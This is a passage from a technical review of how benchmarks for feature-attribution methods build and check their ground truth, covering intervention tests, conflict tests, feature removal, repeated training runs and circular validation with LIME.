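The September 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derives its ground truth from interventions on the trained model, which avoids having to assume that the model learned a particular rule. But the ground truth depends on the choice of intervention, as their results on tabular data show.

Each table has three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A column's importance is measured as the change in the model's output when the column's value is lowered by one step, which keeps the altered row within the range of the training data. These scores are then compared with those of six attribution methods, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

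| Method | Similarity on tables | Similarity on bird silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 |
| LORE | 0.784 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 |

The gradient method's near-perfect score on tables was almost inevitable. A gradient is the slope of the output, and for a small step

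f(x) − f(x − 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × slope.

The benchmark and the method therefore measure nearly the same thing. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP compare the input with a baseline of zero, which is a much larger change. If a model outputs "no" when a column is below 0.5 and "yes" when it is above, lowering the value from 0.9 to 0.89 has no effect, while lowering it to 0 changes the output to "no". A method that gives this column high importance is right about the large change but gets a lower score on the benchmark.

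On the silhouettes, the intervention removes a whole part of the bird, and the gradient method's advantage disappears. The two tests also use different data and networks, so the size of the intervention may not be the only reason.

Like a deletion test, the framework can miss evidence when either of two parts would be enough on its own. It also needs data from which the designer can remove parts cleanly, and it is hard to remove, for example, a bird's wings from an ordinary photograph. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real applications.

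### Testing a trained model against rival rules

For a benchmark with an ordinary trained model and a planted answer, an easy check is to train a simple classifier without access to the planted feature. The classifier might use only the number of edges in a graph, the average brightness of an image or the length of a text. If it is as accurate as the network, the network didn't need the planted rule. This check would have revealed the average-degree shortcut in BA2Motif. It doesn't show which rule the network learned, and if the simple classifier fails, that rules out only the shortcut it could have used.

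Finding out which rule a network learned requires inputs on which the planted rule and alternative rules give different answers. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) built such inputs into their benchmark in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Each image contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. In one task, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present.

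| Large box | Small box | Planted rule: both boxes | Rival rule: large box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The two rules disagree only in the third row. Kim and colleagues tested the network on new images of all 12 combinations, and it was almost perfect on each. Because some combinations differ by a single object, they could also check whether that object changed the prediction. This excludes every rival rule that depends only on which letters and boxes are present, but the network may still need only a corner of a box or one stroke of a letter.

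Kim and colleagues used seven tasks to grade ten attribution methods. Most methods did reasonably well on average when the label depended on one object. When it depended on several, no method averaged more than 0.5 overlap with the answer key, a threshold they considered lenient.

Most designers can't test every combination, so they must choose which conflicts between rules to test. Suppose a designer makes 100 inputs on which the planted rule and one rival give opposite answers, and the model follows the planted rule on 35 of them. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 45%. A model that followed the planted rule would score close to 100%, and one that followed the rival would score close to 0%, so this model seems to follow neither consistently. It may combine the two rules, or another feature of the input may determine which one it uses.

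An ordinary test could easily miss this. If the two rules conflict on only 2% of ordinary inputs, and the model gets 65% of those wrong and all others right, its error rate is

0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013,

so it is 98.7% accurate.

Conflict tests are the feature-level equivalent of behavioural audits that compare a language model's responses to trigger prompts and matched controls. The main weakness of conflict tests is that they can detect only rivals the designer has thought of. Twenty binary features already have more than a million combinations, and the true rival may not be among the twenty. Random labels are safer in this respect because they make all the original features useless, including those nobody has noticed.

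### Removing the planted feature

Another check is to test the model with the planted feature removed, to see whether accuracy falls, and with the planted feature alone. Zhou and colleagues showed why one test is not enough when they re-examined a benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the backgrounds of dog and bird pictures matched the label perfectly. A network trained on these pictures was accurate when it saw only the background, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same data was also accurate when it saw only the animal.

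| Accuracy with only the planted feature | Accuracy without the planted feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Chance | The model relies on the planted feature |
| High | High | Either the planted feature or something else is enough |
| Chance | High | The model ignores the planted feature |
| Chance | Chance | The model needs both, or the altered inputs confuse it |

AttributionLab gives a very small example in which a network ignores part of what was planted. The network was trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both correctly. It also classified both correctly when shown only the objects near the edge, but only one of them when shown only the objects in the centre. This shows that a network can ignore a planted object, but two images are too few to show how often this happens.

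Removal can also show that the model responds to a planted change only some of the time. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test with 100 pairs of texts that differ by a small edit. The model's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions. But the attribution methods found the edited features much better after insertions (best AUROC 0.792) than after removals (0.520). The imperfect ground truth can't explain the whole difference, because it was slightly more reliable for removals.

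A network may change its answer just because an altered input looks strange (last row of the table above). The altered input may also reveal what the designer removed, because a dog-shaped hole in the background still shows that there was a dog.

AttributionLab measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort results. It added extra channels to its handmade network that react unpredictably to any colour outside the intended set, as a trained network might. It then ranked attribution methods with three measures that alter the image, and computed each ranking's correlation with the ranking based on the known answer, where 1 means the two are identical.

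| Measure | Correlation without the unpredictable reactions | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the most important pixels first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove the most important pixels first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: remove random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable reactions, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. Even without them, only Sensitivity-N came close to it.

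One solution is to include the altered inputs in the training data. FunnyBirds does this with birds that lack some parts, and Kim and colleagues did it with their 12 combinations. SIIT similarly trains a network on the kinds of internal swaps later used to test it. But this also changes what the network learns. A network trained on conflict cases has to solve them, so its success doesn't show that a network trained without them would have learned the planted rule. This is usually acceptable for a benchmark, as long as everyone uses networks trained on the full data.

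### How many times should the model be trained?

Two networks trained on the same data can learn different rules because they start from different random weights. A check on one network therefore says little about the next. If a share q of training runs diverge from the planted rule, the chance that n runs include no such case is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a designer needs

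(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With q = 0.1, the chance of seeing none is 5.2% after 28 runs and 4.7% after 29, so 29 runs are enough.

| Share of runs that diverge | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Benchmarks usually use far fewer runs. XAI-Units repeated its experiments on tabular data five times, which gives only a 41% chance of seeing a problem that affects one run in ten. The numbers in the table also assume that the designer's checks always detect a diverging network. If they detect only half of them, a problem that affects 10% of runs is as hard to find as one that affects 5%, and the designer needs 59 runs.

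Training several networks on the same data also helps in judging the explanations. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on one set of beer reviews in which only the articles in the first half were informative. All were more than 97% accurate. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points. The first network put all its attention on these articles, so that run alone would have suggested that attention was an excellent explanation.

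An answer key's suitability can also depend on the type of network. XAI-Units includes images of shapes in which every shape appears equally often on every background. Integrated gradients placed 95% of the importance on the shape in convolutional networks but only 68% in vision transformers. The designers suspect that transformers concentrate less on one area of an image. If so, the lower score partly reflects what the transformers use, and the answer key suits them less well. The method may also explain transformers less well, which is the blame problem again.

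Even if 29 runs show no problem, nearly one run in ten could still diverge. A designer can avoid depending on this estimate by publishing the weights of the networks that passed the checks, so other researchers don't have to train and check their own.

### Checking the answer with the methods under test

Some designers have used an explanation method to confirm the ground truth that they intended to use for grading such methods. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, made images containing circles, squares and crosses. In one task, the label was the weighted sum

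0.55 × circles + 0.27 × squares + 0.18 × crosses,

where each term depends on the number of those shapes. They assumed that a network which predicted this sum accurately must have learned the weights, and used LIME to confirm it.

They first had to show that LIME was reliable. They found that its maps came closer to the planted answer as it used more altered images, and took this as evidence of high fidelity. They then took LIME's agreement with the planted answer as evidence that the answer was right. If LIME and the planted answer shared an error, neither step would reveal it.

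Another of their experiments partly avoids this circularity. They applied LIME to the labelling formula rather than a network, so they knew exactly how the output depended on the shapes. The distance between LIME's maps and the planted answer was 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for the trained networks. The similar distances are reasonable evidence that the networks depended on the shapes roughly as intended, but they don't show that LIME is as reliable on a network as on a simple formula.

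They could have checked the networks without LIME or any other explanation method. Each image contained at most six shapes, so keeping or removing each one gave at most 2⁶ = 64 versions of the image. Their version of LIME already ran the network on all of these versions and fitted a linear model to the outputs. Comparing those outputs directly with the formula would have tested how the network depended on the shapes.
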